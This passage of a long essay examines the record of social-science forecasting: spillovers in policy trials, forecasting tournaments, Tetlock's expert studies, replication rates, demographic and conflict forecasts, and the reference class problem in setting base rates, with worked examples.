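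After eight months, people offered help were more likely to have a stable job. The advantage then faded, and part of it had come at the expense of eligible people who were not offered help, especially where jobs were scarce. Crépon and colleagues concluded that the programme had very little net benefit, although it would have looked successful in an ordinary trial, which would not have measured the losses to others.

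Effects on other people can also be positive. Dennis Egger and colleagues studied a charity's one-off payments of about $1,000 to more than 10,500 poor households in rural Kenya. The money went to randomly chosen villages among the 653 in the study. The payments came to over 15% of local output, yet they hardly raised prices, which would have hurt the neighbours. Recipients spent much of the money at local businesses, and households that had received nothing also spent more. Egger and colleagues estimated that each dollar raised local output by about $2.50, so a trial that measured only the recipients' gains would have understated the benefit.

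Both results are consistent with ordinary economics. If Kenyan shops and mills could serve more customers without much extra cost, new spending would raise output more than prices. Where the French labour market was weak, there were few vacancies, so an applicant who got a job was more likely to displace another. But this explanation is easier to give after the results are known. To predict the Kenyan result, a forecaster would have needed to know how much spare capacity the businesses had.

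### From the trial to the country

A forecaster who is good at predicting trials may therefore not be good at predicting the effects of policies. All but two of the studies that passed Vivalt's first screening were randomised, and most trials compare individuals. An AI model that predicted the job-search trial perfectly would give 10 or 16, but the effect on the whole town is 4. The tax records used by Chetty and colleagues have a similar gap, since they show what trainees gained but not who would otherwise have had their jobs.

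Trials that assign whole towns or villages come closer to the conditions of a national programme, but they still differ from one. The money in Kenya came from outside the area, whereas a national programme would have to raise it through taxes or borrowing, and the people who paid would have less to spend. An experiment that compares one village with the next cannot measure the effects of taxes, national wage levels or migration between regions.

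Ludwig, Kling and Mullainathan (2011), in *Mechanism Experiments and Policy Evaluations*, propose learning more from trials by testing the reason a policy is supposed to work. Some police forces pursue minor offences such as vandalism because they believe visible disorder encourages serious crime. A full trial would have to change policing across many neighbourhoods. It would be much cheaper to buy some used cars, break the windows of half of them, park them in randomly chosen streets and see whether serious crime rises. If it doesn't, the full trial may be unnecessary. If it does, the finding may apply in more places than the results of a trial of one city's police, because many policies rely on the same cause.

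Their main example also shows a limit of this approach. In the 1990s an American housing experiment enrolled about 4,600 poor families and gave some of them vouchers usable only in neighbourhoods with a poverty rate below 10%. The vouchers reduced obesity among adults, which is good evidence that neighbourhoods affect health. But if every poor family in the country had such a voucher, poverty would soon rise in the neighbourhoods that now have little of it, and some of their present residents might leave. The experiment could not measure the effect of these changes, because 4,600 families spread over several cities were too few to change the places they moved to.

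Forecasters can use past trials to get a base rate for direct effects, which they should lower to account for selective publication, unusual participants and weaker delivery. No comparable figure exists for how effects on participants translate into effects on a whole society. In France the wider effects cancelled most of the gain, while in Kenya they added to it, so a standard discount would have been wrong in at least one country.

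## How other social sciences compare with economics

Most of the forecasts discussed so far came from economists. Anyone who uses them to judge social science as a whole is assuming that psychologists, political scientists, sociologists and demographers predict about as well as economists do. That assumption is easiest to check where people from several fields answered the same questions, or where one project repeated published studies from several fields. Each field's own forecasts are harder to compare, because forecasting the number of pensioners is very different from forecasting a civil war.

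### Twelve social trends in the pandemic

The Forecasting Collaborative (2023), in *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change*, reported on two tournaments that this network of researchers ran during the first year of COVID-19. Teams of social scientists predicted up to twelve measures of American life, month by month:

- life satisfaction, and positive and negative emotion on social media;
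- support for Democrats, support for Republicans, and political polarisation;
- bias about Asian Americans, African Americans and women's careers, with an explicit and an implicit measure of each.

Explicit bias is what people say about their own attitudes. Psychologists infer implicit bias from how quickly people sort words and pictures.

In the first tournament, 86 teams submitted 359 forecasts for May 2020 to April 2021, after seeing 39 months of past data. In the second, 120 teams submitted 546 forecasts for the last six of those months, after seeing six more months of data. The organisers compared the forecasts with those from three simple rules: the past average, a straight-line trend, and a *random walk*, in which each month's value is the previous month's plus a random change of the usual size.

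In the first tournament, the scientists were clearly better than all three rules on only one measure, explicit bias about women's careers. In the second, they were better on five, all measures of racial or gender bias. On polarisation, a straight line through past data had about half the scientists' error.

The organisers also gave the first tournament's data to 802 members of the American public. Overall, the scientists were no more accurate than the public. The scientists did better on life satisfaction, polarisation and the two measures of bias about women's careers, but not on the other eight measures.

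The errors were large on some measures and small on others. The organisers divided each error by the measure's typical monthly change before the pandemic. In the first tournament, the average team's error was about one typical monthly change on the easiest measure and nearly six on the hardest. Party support was among the hardest to predict, although good national polls measured it.

The pandemic was already under way when the teams made their forecasts, and many had chosen to take part because they studied these subjects, so the test was fairer than a pandemic year might suggest. Their forecasts mostly started from the last few data points. Several measures then jumped and later drifted back towards their old levels, so the teams were less accurate about the first six months than about the last six, although forecasts usually get worse further ahead. A calmer year would have reduced the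 teams' errors, but also those of the simple rules.

#### What the better teams did

About half the teams relied on theory or intuition rather than a statistical model of past data. Teams that used a model outperformed the public in the first tournament, but the others did not. Simple models were more accurate than complicated ones. Teams also did better if a member had published research on the topic or had entered a forecasting tournament before, but confident teams were no more accurate than others.

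These differences were small. After the organisers adjusted for some measures being harder to predict than others, everything they recorded about the teams and their methods explained only about 4% of the variation in accuracy. Only one of the first tournament's winners won again in the second, which suggests that luck mattered a good deal. Fresh data helped teams more than practice did. Teams that entered both tournaments predicted the final six months better the second time, but newcomers with the same data did just as well.

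A companion study of psychologists' predictions had similarly disappointing results, according to a researcher interviewed by PsyPost. These results look much like economists' record on recessions, and both cover only unconditional forecasts.

### Tetlock's experts

The political psychologist Philip Tetlock ran the largest test of experts from different fields on the same kinds of question, published in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*. Some 280 economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists made about 28,000 predictions over many years (Gardner and Tetlock 2011, *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance*).

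A typical question asked the expert how likely each of three outcomes was. *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, by Collins, gives the example of growth below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%. Tetlock compared the experts' answers with those of an imaginary chimpanzee throwing darts, which gives each outcome a one-in-three chance, and with a rule that predicted more of the same. The average expert did slightly better than the chimpanzee and slightly worse than the rule. Formal statistical models did better than both the experts and the rule.

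The study has a reputation for being harsher on experts than it is. In *Foxes More Right Than Hedgehogs*, Swedroe (2015) wrote that the experts were no better than chimps. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) reject that reading in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, and Collins points out that a group of Berkeley undergraduates did far worse than the experts. Bryan Caplan objects in *Tackling Tetlock* that the study left out questions on which experts agree. If so, the study measures how well experts do on questions that divide them, and understates how much they know. Caplan's objection is a good defence of expertise, but it doesn't excuse the experts for doing worse than a rule that anyone could apply.

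Swedroe reports that economists, political scientists, journalists and historians were about equally accurate, and that long experience and access to secret information didn't help. The experts were also hardly more accurate within their own speciality than outside it.

How the experts thought mattered more. Tetlock called experts who applied one big idea to everything *hedgehogs*, and those who drew on many ideas and doubted all of them *foxes*. Foxes were more accurate, partly because they changed their minds more readily. According to Collins, when an outcome surprised them, foxes revised their beliefs by 59% of the amount probability theory required, and hedgehogs by 19%.

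Tetlock later recruited thousands of volunteers for a forecasting tournament funded by American intelligence agencies. In a class published by Edge (2015), he said that the best of them forecast about as accurately 400 days ahead as ordinary forecasters did 80 days ahead. But he added that five years ahead, hardly anyone does much better than chance, and those who do are no more accurate than simple extrapolation.

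### Repeating published studies

Even if economists are no better at forecasting, their findings may be more reliable than those of other fields, and for a while the evidence seemed to support this. In 2015 a large collaboration repeated 100 psychology studies, 97 of which had originally reported a significant effect, and found a significant effect in the same direction for only 36% of those 97. A year later, Colin Camerer and colleagues repeated 18 laboratory experiments from two leading economics journals, and 11 of them (61%) replicated.

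Newer results have removed economics' apparent lead. In 2019 a US defence research agency began funding SCORE, a programme that involved 865 researchers. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) reports one part of the programme, in which researchers repeated studies from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018. Most of the new studies were large enough that they would almost certainly detect an effect of the original size. The table gives the share in which the researchers found a significant effect in the original direction.

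| Field | Earlier project | SCORE |
|---|---|---|
| Economics | 61% of 18 laboratory experiments | 42.5% of 24 papers |
| Business | – | 47% of 36 |
| Psychology | 36% of 97 studies | 49% of 58 |
| Sociology | – | 51% of 18 |
| Political science | – | 52% of 15 |
| Education | – | 63% of 13 |

Economics came last of the six fields, but that means very little because only 24 economics papers were tested. The true rate for economics could easily be anywhere from 25% to 62%, and chance alone would often produce differences between fields as large as these. The samples also differ, since the earlier project covered only laboratory experiments while SCORE included many kinds of economics and finance. The overall rate of 49% is more informative. Tim Parker, a biologist who was not involved, told Zimmer (2026) that it was in line with earlier, smaller studies.

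The replication rate depends heavily on what counts as success. Tyner and colleagues applied 13 criteria and got rates from 29% to 75%. The strictest required the original effect to fall within the new study's margin of error. The most generous pooled the old and new data, so the original study's own data helped to confirm its result.

SCORE also tested whether other researchers could get the published result from the original data, and whether it survived other reasonable methods of analysis. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) summarises the results:

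- Of 143 papers that researchers tried to reproduce from the same data, 74% gave at least approximately the published result. The share was 91% where the original authors had shared both data and code.
- At least five analysts independently reanalysed the data behind each of 100 papers. They reached the original conclusion 74% of the time and the opposite one 2% of the time.

No field did consistently best across these tests and the replications. Economics and political science had higher rates of reproduction, which went along with more available data. In 2024, Abel Brodeur and a large group of colleagues rechecked 110 papers from leading journals in the two fields. They could fully reproduce over 85% of the papers, but only about 70% of the results held up when they changed the analysis. Sharing data makes mistakes easier to find, but it doesn't make a finding more useful for predicting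 the future.

### Why a finding can replicate and still predict little

The median effect in SCORE's replications was a correlation of 0.10, compared with 0.25 in the original studies. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation it explains, so a correlation of 0.10 explains only 1%. Using such a finding to predict people's scores would reduce the typical error by about half of one per cent. An effect this small can still be worth having, but it hardly helps anyone forecast what a person or a country will do.

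Research on civil war shows that a model can identify real risk factors and still be of little use for predicting where the next war will start. In 2010 Michael Ward, Brian Greenhill and Kristin Bakke re-examined two influential statistical models of where civil wars begin. One linked war to poverty, mountainous terrain and several other conditions, and most of these links were statistically significant. Yet it gave none of the 107 outbreaks in its own data a probability above 50%. That threshold is a harsh test, because wars began in under 2% of the cases, and even a country with ten times the usual risk would probably stay at peace.

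A finding can also replicate in every trial and still fail to hold when everybody acts on it. Ordinary trials of the French job-search programme might have found the same gain in town after town, but none would have counted the jobs that other people missed out on, so repeating the trial would not have revealed those losses.

If a survey question is misleading or the researchers have overlooked a common cause, a second team that repeats the study with the same design will probably get the same wrong answer. Tyner and colleagues make this point themselves.

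### Population

Demographers have an advantage over most other forecasters because everyone who will be 25 or older in 2050 is already alive, and death rates at most ages change slowly. To project a population, they start with the number of people of each age, subtract expected deaths as each group ages, add expected births and adjust for migration.

The age structure helps forecasters predict even the number of births. Suppose a country has 1 million women aged 20 to 39 and 1.5 million girls under 20. In twenty years, about 1.45 million of those girls will be alive and aged 20 to 39. Even if the birth rate among women of that age has fallen by a quarter, there will be about 9% more births than now. A forecaster who looked only at the falling birth rate would wrongly expect fewer births.

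Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* quotes a 1980 forecast that world population would rise from 4.1 billion in 1975 to 6.35 billion in 2000. The actual figure was about 6.15 billion, so the forecast was about 3% too high. That error is small next to those of economists, but world population was easy to predict over that period. Extending the early-1970s growth of about 75 million people a year gives 6.0 billion for 2000, which is slightly closer to the actual figure. The advantage of demographic methods is clearer in forecasts of particular age groups, such as schoolchildren or pensioners.

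Errors for single countries are larger, because they can't cancel out and because migration matters. A panel of the US National Research Council found in 2000 that the United Nations' projections for individual countries were off by an average of about 5% after five years and 17% after thirty. Demographers have also been badly wrong when people changed how many children they had. In the 1940s, before the size of the baby boom was clear, an official American forecast predicted that the country's population would peak at about 165 million around 1990, but it passed that number in 1955.

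### War and instability

Political scientists are better at identifying which countries are at risk of a crisis than at predicting when one will start. In 2010 Jack Goldstone and colleagues published a model that used only a few facts about a country, including its type of government and infant mortality. The model was over 80% accurate at distinguishing, two years ahead, countries that would have a civil war or similar crisis from those that would stay stable.

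That is real skill, but crises are so rare that most warnings would still be false alarms. Suppose crises begin in 3 of 160 countries in a year, and a model correctly classifies 80% of the countries that will have one and 80% of those that won't. It will flag about 34 countries, and only two or three of them will have a crisis. A flagged country is nearly four times as likely as the average country to have a crisis, which is useful to an aid agency deciding where to keep supplies but much less useful to a government deciding whether to evacuate its citizens.

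The Arab uprisings of 2011 showed the same limit. Gardner and Tetlock write that intelligence analysts knew conditions in Tunisia and Egypt could cause unrest, but that those conditions had existed for decades.

Slow changes are a better subject for long forecasts. In 1988 and 1997 Tetlock asked specialists and other well-informed people which countries would openly become nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked which borders would change. After the last deadline passed in 2022, Tetlock and colleagues scored the answers by the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), so lower scores are better.

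| | Specialists | Others | Always giving the overall frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| New nuclear powers | 0.034 | 0.057 | about 0.08 |
| Border changes | 0.097 | 0.092 | about 0.13 |

Both groups did better than a forecast based on the overall frequency, which nobody could have known in advance. Specialists were better than others on nuclear weapons but not on borders. The samples were tiny, with 15 nuclear specialists and 9 border specialists, and only India, Pakistan and North Korea became declared nuclear powers in the period. Tetlock also chose slow-moving subjects to give the forecasters a chance. Even so, the results suggest that his pessimism about five-year forecasts applies much more to some questions than to others. A nuclear programme takes years and leaves evidence that specialists can interpret, whereas a border can move after one lost battle, which specialists have no obvious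 way to predict.

### The youth crime wave that did not come

In the mid-1990s several prominent American scholars warned of a surge in youth violence. The political scientist James Q. Wilson wrote in 1995 that by 2000 there would be a million more Americans aged 14 to 17. He expected half of them to be male and 6% of those males to become serious repeat offenders, an increase of 30,000. The 6% came from a study of boys born in Philadelphia in 1945, in which about that share committed roughly half of the recorded offences.

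Another political scientist, John DiIulio, used the same percentage to predict 270,000 more "super-predators" by 2010 than in 1990. He applied it to an expected increase of 4.5 million boys under 18, which included small children, as the legal scholar Franklin Zimring pointed out at the time. The criminologist James Alan Fox, who was more careful, projected that the number of killers aged 14 to 17 would rise from about 4,000 a year to nearly 5,000 by 2005 if the rate of offending in that age group merely stayed the same.

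The number of teenagers grew as predicted, but the expected crime wave never came. Arrests of under-18s for murder had peaked in 1993, before the best-known warnings appeared, and fell by about two-thirds by the end of the decade. Criminologists still disagree about how much the end of the crack epidemic, policing and a strong economy each contributed to the fall.

The forecasters had a good demographic forecast, but they assumed that the rate of youth offending would stay the same or get worse. A prediction of no change in youth murders would also have been wrong, but by less. Meanwhile, nearly every state made it easier to try children as adults. In 2012 DiIulio and Fox joined a brief to the US Supreme Court which acknowledged that the predicted wave had never come.

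### The field or the task

The table sets these results beside economists' recession forecasts.

| Field | Task | Benchmark | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economics | Recessions, a year ahead | Always "no recession" | Slightly worse |
| Several social sciences | Twelve social trends, 2020–21 | Three simple rules | Beat all three on 1 measure, later on 5 |
| Several social sciences | The same trends, first tournament | The public | Better on 4 measures |
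| Several fields | Political and economic events | "More of the same" | Slightly worse |
| Demography | World population, 1975–2000 | The same increase every year | About equal |
| Political science | New nuclear powers, up to 25 years ahead | Overall frequency | Better |
| Political science | Border changes, up to 25 years ahead | Overall frequency | Better, but specialists had no edge |
| Political science and criminology | Youth murders after 1995 | No change | Worse |

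Most of these differences reflect the difficulty of the task. Tetlock found that people's field hardly affected how well they answered the same kinds of question. Within a single field, results varied enormously from task to task. Wilson correctly calculated the number of teenagers but was wrong about how they would behave. Economists predicted quite accurately who would pay the 2025 tariffs at the border, but they could not predict recessions a year ahead. Forecasters did well when the outcome depended on slow-changing things that somebody had already measured, and badly when it depended on when many people would change their behaviour.

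Some differences do come from the fields themselves. Data are more available in economics and political science largely because of their journals' rules, which other fields could copy. Economists have also built models for predicting how people respond to prices, and they often advise on policies that change prices. Those models partly explain their success with road charges, though the task was also fairly easy. Other social sciences have produced little comparable to the auctions and matching schemes that economists have designed.

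Economics looks fairly typical of social science in its forecasts of what a whole society will do, which are the least admired part of its record. Its most admired successes are the least typical of social science, so they are weak evidence about what a sociologist or a political scientist could predict.

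## How to turn the record into a base rate

A government considering an untried reform would like to know how often social scientists have been right about similar reforms. The record contains several answers, because any reform belongs to several groups of past cases, each with its own rate of correct predictions. Replacing a country's pension system, for example, is an economic policy, a national programme, a change in financial incentives and a reform that nobody can test first.

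Philosophers call this the *reference class problem*. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that it arises in some form under every major account of probability. Suppose we want the chance that John Smith, an Englishman of 50 with tuberculosis, will live to 61. The death rate among Englishmen of 50 gives him a much better chance than the death rate among people with tuberculosis. Hájek suggests that we ask only for Smith's chance *given* a stated description, rather than his chance as such. Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, replies that even a full description doesn't determine the probability, since two mortality tables can give different death rates for the same kind of person.

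A base rate can depend heavily on the choice of reference class. Roth and Tolbert (2025) give an example in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale*. (This is Aaron Roth, a computer scientist, not the economist who redesigned the residency match.) Of the 1,000 people at a rodeo, only 10 paid to enter. Nine of the ten boy scouts there paid, and so did two of the three Canadians. Alfred is a Canadian scout. The chance that he paid is 1% if we class him with everyone at the rodeo, 90% with the scouts and 67% with the Canadians. The traditional advice is to use the narrowest class with reliable data, but the narrowest class here, Canadian scouts, contains only Alfred.

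In this example a careful reader can work out the answer. Nine scouts and two Canadians would make eleven payers, but only ten people paid, so someone is in both groups, and that can only be Alfred. Records of social policy almost never allow such a check. *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024) points out, in a discussion of risk scores, that no one has a general method for finding the right class.

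### The case for base rates

Base rates are still worth having, because people who ignore them forecast badly. *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993) argues that decision makers tend to treat each problem as unique and neglect the statistics of the past. The paper calls this the *inside view*, a forecast built from the details of the plan, and contrasts it with the *outside view*, which starts from how similar plans turned out.

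Their best-known example, which *Kahneman's Planning Anecdote* reproduces, is a team that Kahneman joined in 1976 to write a school curriculum in Israel. After about a year, each member wrote down how much longer the team would need, and the answers ranged from 18 to 30 months. Somebody then asked the team's curriculum expert how long similar teams had taken. He realised that about 40% had never finished, and that the others had needed seven to ten years. He also thought this team was slightly below average. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later, and schools rarely used the curriculum.

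The expert had known all this when he wrote down his own optimistic estimate. But the story doesn't show that outside views are accurate, and Kahneman told McKinsey Quarterly that the accuracy of this one was "surely a fluke". He defends the method on general grounds. Someone guessing a woman's height should start from the average for women in her city, and move up after learning that her son is a basketball star.

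Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, turned the idea into a procedure for construction projects:

1. Find a class of similar past projects, broad enough for statistics but narrow enough to be comparable.
2. Work out how far those projects went over budget.
3. Place the new project in that distribution.

In a class of 172 road projects, for example, 80% cost no more than 32% over budget. A planner who estimates that a motorway will cost £100 million should therefore ask for £132 million if they will accept a one-in-five risk of overspending, or £115 million if they will accept an even chance. None of the several hundred transport forecasts that Flyvbjerg and his colleagues had reviewed used this method.

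Britain made this method compulsory for large public projects in 2003. Park (2021), in *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*, found that 39 transport projects approved after that went over budget by 5% on average, compared with 38% in an earlier study of 50 public projects. The earlier study covered more kinds of project, which weakens the comparison. Park also compared Britain with the United States, which did not adopt the method. British planners aimed for a 50% chance of staying within budget, and 62% of projects did so. American planners aimed for a 70% chance, but 53% of projects stayed within budget. The method adds money to the budget, so these results don't show that projects became cheaper. A Danish scheme to replace the country's railway signals used the method and still missed its objectives, according to *The processes of public megaproject cost estimation*.

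Construction is about the best case for base rates, because thousands of projects have a recorded budget and final cost. Even so, the base rate depends heavily on the type of project. *Towards a Theory of Modular Natives* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Christodoulou, 2026) compared 11,011 projects of 23 types. The table shows six of those types.

| Type of project | Average overrun | Share more than 50% over budget |
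|---|---|---|
| Solar power | 1% | 2% |
| Roads | 15% | 10% |
| Rail | 39% | 27% |
| IT | 73% | 18% |
| Nuclear power | 120% | 55% |
| Olympic Games | 157% | 76% |

Suppose a company plans a power station made of small, identical reactors from a factory. A critic will class it with nuclear power and expect the cost to double. The company will class it with solar farms, because it also repeats one module many times, and expect almost no overrun. Both are taking an outside view, but they compare the station to different kinds of project. Flyvbjerg and colleagues think solar projects stay on budget because they repeat a module, so the company's argument has some basis, but their data can't show how much of that advantage a reactor would share.

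### What people mean by "outside view"

Kahneman's term "outside view" has since spread to methods with much less evidence behind them. In *Taboo "Outside View"*, Kokotajlo (2021) lists things that people in debates about the future of AI call the outside view. They include extending a trend, averaging several methods, deferring to experts, correcting for a suspected bias and distrusting any idea that sounds like science fiction. One well-known forecasting model appears both on this list and on his list of inside views. He guesses that only about a fifth of the uses he hears involve a reference class.

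Kokotajlo doesn't object to any of these methods, but he thinks the evidence for reference classes makes the others look better than they are. He wants people to drop the term and name the method they used. He also separates a reference class from an *analogy*, which has fewer cases and looser similarities. One reader replied to his post that a permanent ban is too strong, since people can misuse any term. Another reader keeps the distinction but draws it between arguments from patterns and arguments from mechanisms.

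His point applies to economics. "Economists missed the recessions, so I doubt their forecast for this reform" is an analogy rather than a base rate, unless the speaker has counted how often forecasts for past reforms were right. A more ingenious suggestion by Robin Hanson has the same problem. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, had said that no past situation was similar enough to give an outside view of when AI would arrive. In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, Hanson (2005) responded by proposing the class of cases in which someone had predicted an event unlike any other. That is a real class, and its base rate would be interesting, but somebody would first have to list the predictions and count how many came true.

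### A worked example

The counts in this example are invented. Suppose a researcher finds 12 markets that economists designed, of which 9 succeeded, and 10 national programmes, of which 3 succeeded. A common rule for estimating the chance of success next time is

(*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2),

where *s* is the number of successes and *n* the number of cases. The rule adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, which prevents absurd confidence when cases are few. After two successes in two attempts, it gives 75% rather than 100%.

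| Class | Successes | Cases | Simple share | With the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designed markets | 9 | 12 | 75% | 71% |
| National programmes | 3 | 10 | 30% | 33% |
| Both together | 12 | 22 | 55% | 54% |

The choice of class matters much more here than the statistical technique. Switching from one class to the other changes the answer by 38 percentage points, while using the rule instead of the simple share changes each answer by at most four.

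If the two classes are combined, the estimate depends on how many cases of each kind the researcher happened to collect. With 40 designed markets, 30 of them successful, and the same 10 programmes, the combined estimate would be 65%, even though nothing about markets or programmes would have changed. Designed markets are also easier to find, because their designers write about them.

The researcher also has to decide what counts as a success. The success rate in Stevenson's crime trials is 24% if a benefit has to be statistically significant to count, and 63% if it doesn't. Even after the researcher has settled the class of cases and the definition of success, there are so few cases that the true rate could easily be anywhere from 51% to 89% for the markets and from 14% to 56% for the programmes.

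### Correcting for missing failures

Suppose people report every success but only half of the failures. If 60 of 100 attempts succeeded, the record would contain 60 successes and 20 failures, so the success rate in the record would be 75% instead of 60%.

To work backwards from the record, let *p* be the true success rate. For every attempt, the record contains *p* successes and (1 − *p*)/2 failures on average, so the observed success rate is

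*p* / [*p* + (1 − *p*)/2] = 2*p* / (1 + *p*).

If the observed rate is 0.75, then 2*p* = 0.75 + 0.75*p*, so 1.25*p* = 0.75 and *p* = 0.6. It makes no difference if people report only some of the successes, as long as they report failures half as often. More generally, if the observed rate is *q* and people report failures *k* times as often as successes, the true rate is

*p* = *kq* / (1 − *q* + *kq*).

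| Failures reported, compared with successes | True rate when the record shows 75% |
|---|---|
| Equally often | 75% |
| Half as often | 60% |
| A quarter as often | 43% |
| A tenth as often | 23% |

Successes may also be missing from the record of national programmes, as old-age pensions were from the evaluations that Rossi summed up. If successes were half as likely as failures to enter the record, the true count would be 6 rather than the recorded 3, and the success rate would be 6 out of 13, or 46%. Correcting the designed markets for missing failures would lower their success rate to 60%. Together, these two modest and plausible corrections would remove about two-thirds of the gap between the classes.

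Nobody can learn *k* from the successes and failures that reached the record. The best remedy is to start from a list made before the results were known, such as a register of trials or every auction an agency has announced, and then find out what happened to each entry. DellaVigna and Linos did something close to this for nudges. Abandoned projects are especially easy to miss. Park's study covers only completed projects, so it leaves out those that governments cancelled, which she says include many of the worst. If Kahneman's expert had considered only the teams that finished their curricula, he would have predicted seven to ten years and overlooked a 40% chance of never finishing.

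### Borrowing from related classes

Treating designed markets and national programmes as one class assumes they have the same success rate. Treating them separately assumes that neither tells us anything about the other. *Partial pooling* is a compromise, in which each class's estimate is a weighted average of its own rate and the overall rate. The weight on its own rate is

*w* = τ² / (τ² + σ²).

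Here σ measures how far luck is likely to have moved a class's observed rate from its true rate, and τ measures how much the true rates differ between classes. A class with many cases has a small σ, so its estimate stays close to its observed rate, while the estimate for a class with few cases moves further towards the overall rate, as the textbook chapter *Hierarchical Models and Partial Pooling* explains. The rule with the imaginary cases is similar, but it pulls every class towards 50%, whatever the rates in other classes. Partial pooling replaces that adjustment, so the calculation below starts from the simple shares.

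For the designed markets, σ² is roughly 0.75 × 0.25 / 12, or 0.0156, which makes σ about 12.5 percentage points. If τ is 15 points, τ² is 0.0225 and *w* is 0.0225 / 0.0381, or 0.59. The estimate is then 0.59 × 75% + 0.41 × 55%, or about 67%. Other values of τ give quite different results.

| Assumed τ | Designed markets | National programmes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 55% | 55% |
| 5 points | 57% | 52% |
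| 15 points | 67% | 42% |
| 30 points | 72% | 35% |

Statisticians normally estimate τ by taking the variation between the classes' observed rates and subtracting the amount expected from chance. With only two classes this hardly works, just as measuring two people tells you little about how much heights vary. The gap between 75% and 30% suggests a τ of about 29 points, but a standard 95% range would run from about 4 points, where the two estimates nearly coincide, to the largest spread that percentages allow.

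An analyst with few classes therefore has to assume how much such classes usually differ. Gelman's *Prior distributions for variance parameters in hierarchical models* (2006) shows that some popular assumptions that seem neutral cause serious problems, and recommends mild ones that rule out only implausibly large differences. It is better still to collect more classes, as Vivalt did with evaluations covering 20 kinds of development programme.

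A reform unlike anything in the record forms a class with no cases, so partial pooling gives all the weight to the overall rate of 55%. But if τ is 29 points, the true rate for the new class could easily be 26% or 84%.

### Features for choosing a class

An analyst could group cases by whatever makes them predictable, rather than by convenient labels such as "economics" and "national programmes". Research on expert judgement suggests where to start. The psychologist Gary Klein spent his career admiring experts, such as fire commanders who sense that a house is about to collapse and nurses who spot infections in newborns before blood tests do. Kahneman, who spent his career documenting experts' mistakes, drew on about 20 studies in which simple statistical formulas almost always predicted better than human judges, mostly clinical psychologists.

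When they compared notes, they mostly agreed. Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, conclude that an expert's intuition deserves trust if the environment is predictable and the expert has had a good chance to learn its patterns. The expert's own confidence is a poor guide. Their subject was quick judgement by individuals, not economic models, but the same conditions ought to matter for both. Together with the record of economics, they suggest five features:

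- *Enforceable rules.* If someone can hold people to the rules, there are fewer things they might do.
- *Fast feedback.* Designers who see results within weeks can find their mistakes and correct them.
- *A chance to test.* A laboratory, a simulation on real data or a trial period can expose a flaw before it does much harm.
- *Closeness to past experience.* Forecasters without precedents have to borrow them. Nobody has ever run a fleet of fusion power plants, so planners who estimate their cost use fission plants, large scientific facilities, space missions and transport projects. *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026) calls this the only practical option, but questions whether the risks carry over.
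- *Few reactions by outsiders.* A forecast is easier if people whom the change doesn't target have little reason to respond to it.

The table is a rough scoring of six cases, in which "yes" always means easier to predict.

| Case | Enforceable rules | Fast feedback | Chance to test | Close to past experience | Few outside reactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residency match redesign | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
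| First US spectrum auctions | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Boston school choice | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Stockholm congestion charge | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| NAFTA | Yes | No | No | Partly | No |
| Russia's market reforms | No | No | No | Partly | No |

By these scores, the pension reform looks much more like the last two cases than the first four. A government can enforce contribution rules, but the full results will take decades, and employers, banks and families will adjust to them.

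### Features chosen after the event

Fast feedback separates the four cases in which designers or forecasters did fairly well from the two in which they did badly. This is weak evidence that fast feedback matters, because whoever drew up the list already knew the results. If a coin toss decided whether each of the six cases had some feature, that feature would have a 1 in 32 chance of separating the successes from the failures perfectly, in one direction or the other. Someone who considered 50 such features would have about an 80% chance of finding at least one that did. People who want to trust economists, or to distrust them, can therefore find a reference class that supports their view.

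Adding features also divides the cases among more classes. Five yes-or-no features create 32 possible classes, more than the 22 cases in the invented example. If every case ends up in a class of its own, each base rate is either 0% or 100%.

The features have support from elsewhere, which partly answers the objection. Kahneman and Klein took theirs from work on nurses, firefighters and clinicians, and Lucas warned in 1976, before any of the six cases, that people would react to new policies. The features are therefore less likely to fit the cases by coincidence, but an analyst could still have picked them from a longer list because they fit.

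A better answer is to test the list on new cases. The analyst would publish the features and a scoring rule, ask people who don't know the outcomes to score a set of new reforms, and state the expected success rates before checking the outcomes. Pathak and Shi likewise recorded their Boston forecast before seeing the results.

Roth and Tolbert show how such a test can settle a dispute between two classifications. Suppose one analyst expects 70% of all economic policies to succeed, while another expects only 30% of the slow, untested ones to do so. They should collect the policies they disagree about. If 13 of 40 slow, untested policies succeeded, the first analyst's rate is clearly wrong for that group. With enough cases, two methods that make very different predictions can't both fit the data.

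That works for school programmes or road charges, which are numerous, but not for a single decision, as Roth and Tolbert acknowledge. Höltgen says the reference class problem "is not actually a problem", because people can choose whichever method is *calibrated* for the decisions they care about. A method is calibrated if, for example, about 60 of every 100 events to which it gives a 60% chance happen. But Höltgen makes an exception for someone who faces only a few very serious choices, such as a patient choosing a treatment for breast cancer, because errors may not average out over so few.

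A country replaces its pension system perhaps once in several generations, so its government is in much the same position as that patient. An adviser who had only the invented record could honestly give the range from 33% to 71% and say that the pension reform's features put it near the lower end. Giving only the single figure of 54% would hide that the answer depends mostly on the choice of reference class.

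## What the record means for new technologies and high-stakes policy

A government deciding how to respond to a new technology can usually predict less than one replacing its pension system, because nobody yet knows what the technology will be able to do. Its advisers have to predict that before they can estimate the economic effects, and they often get it wrong.

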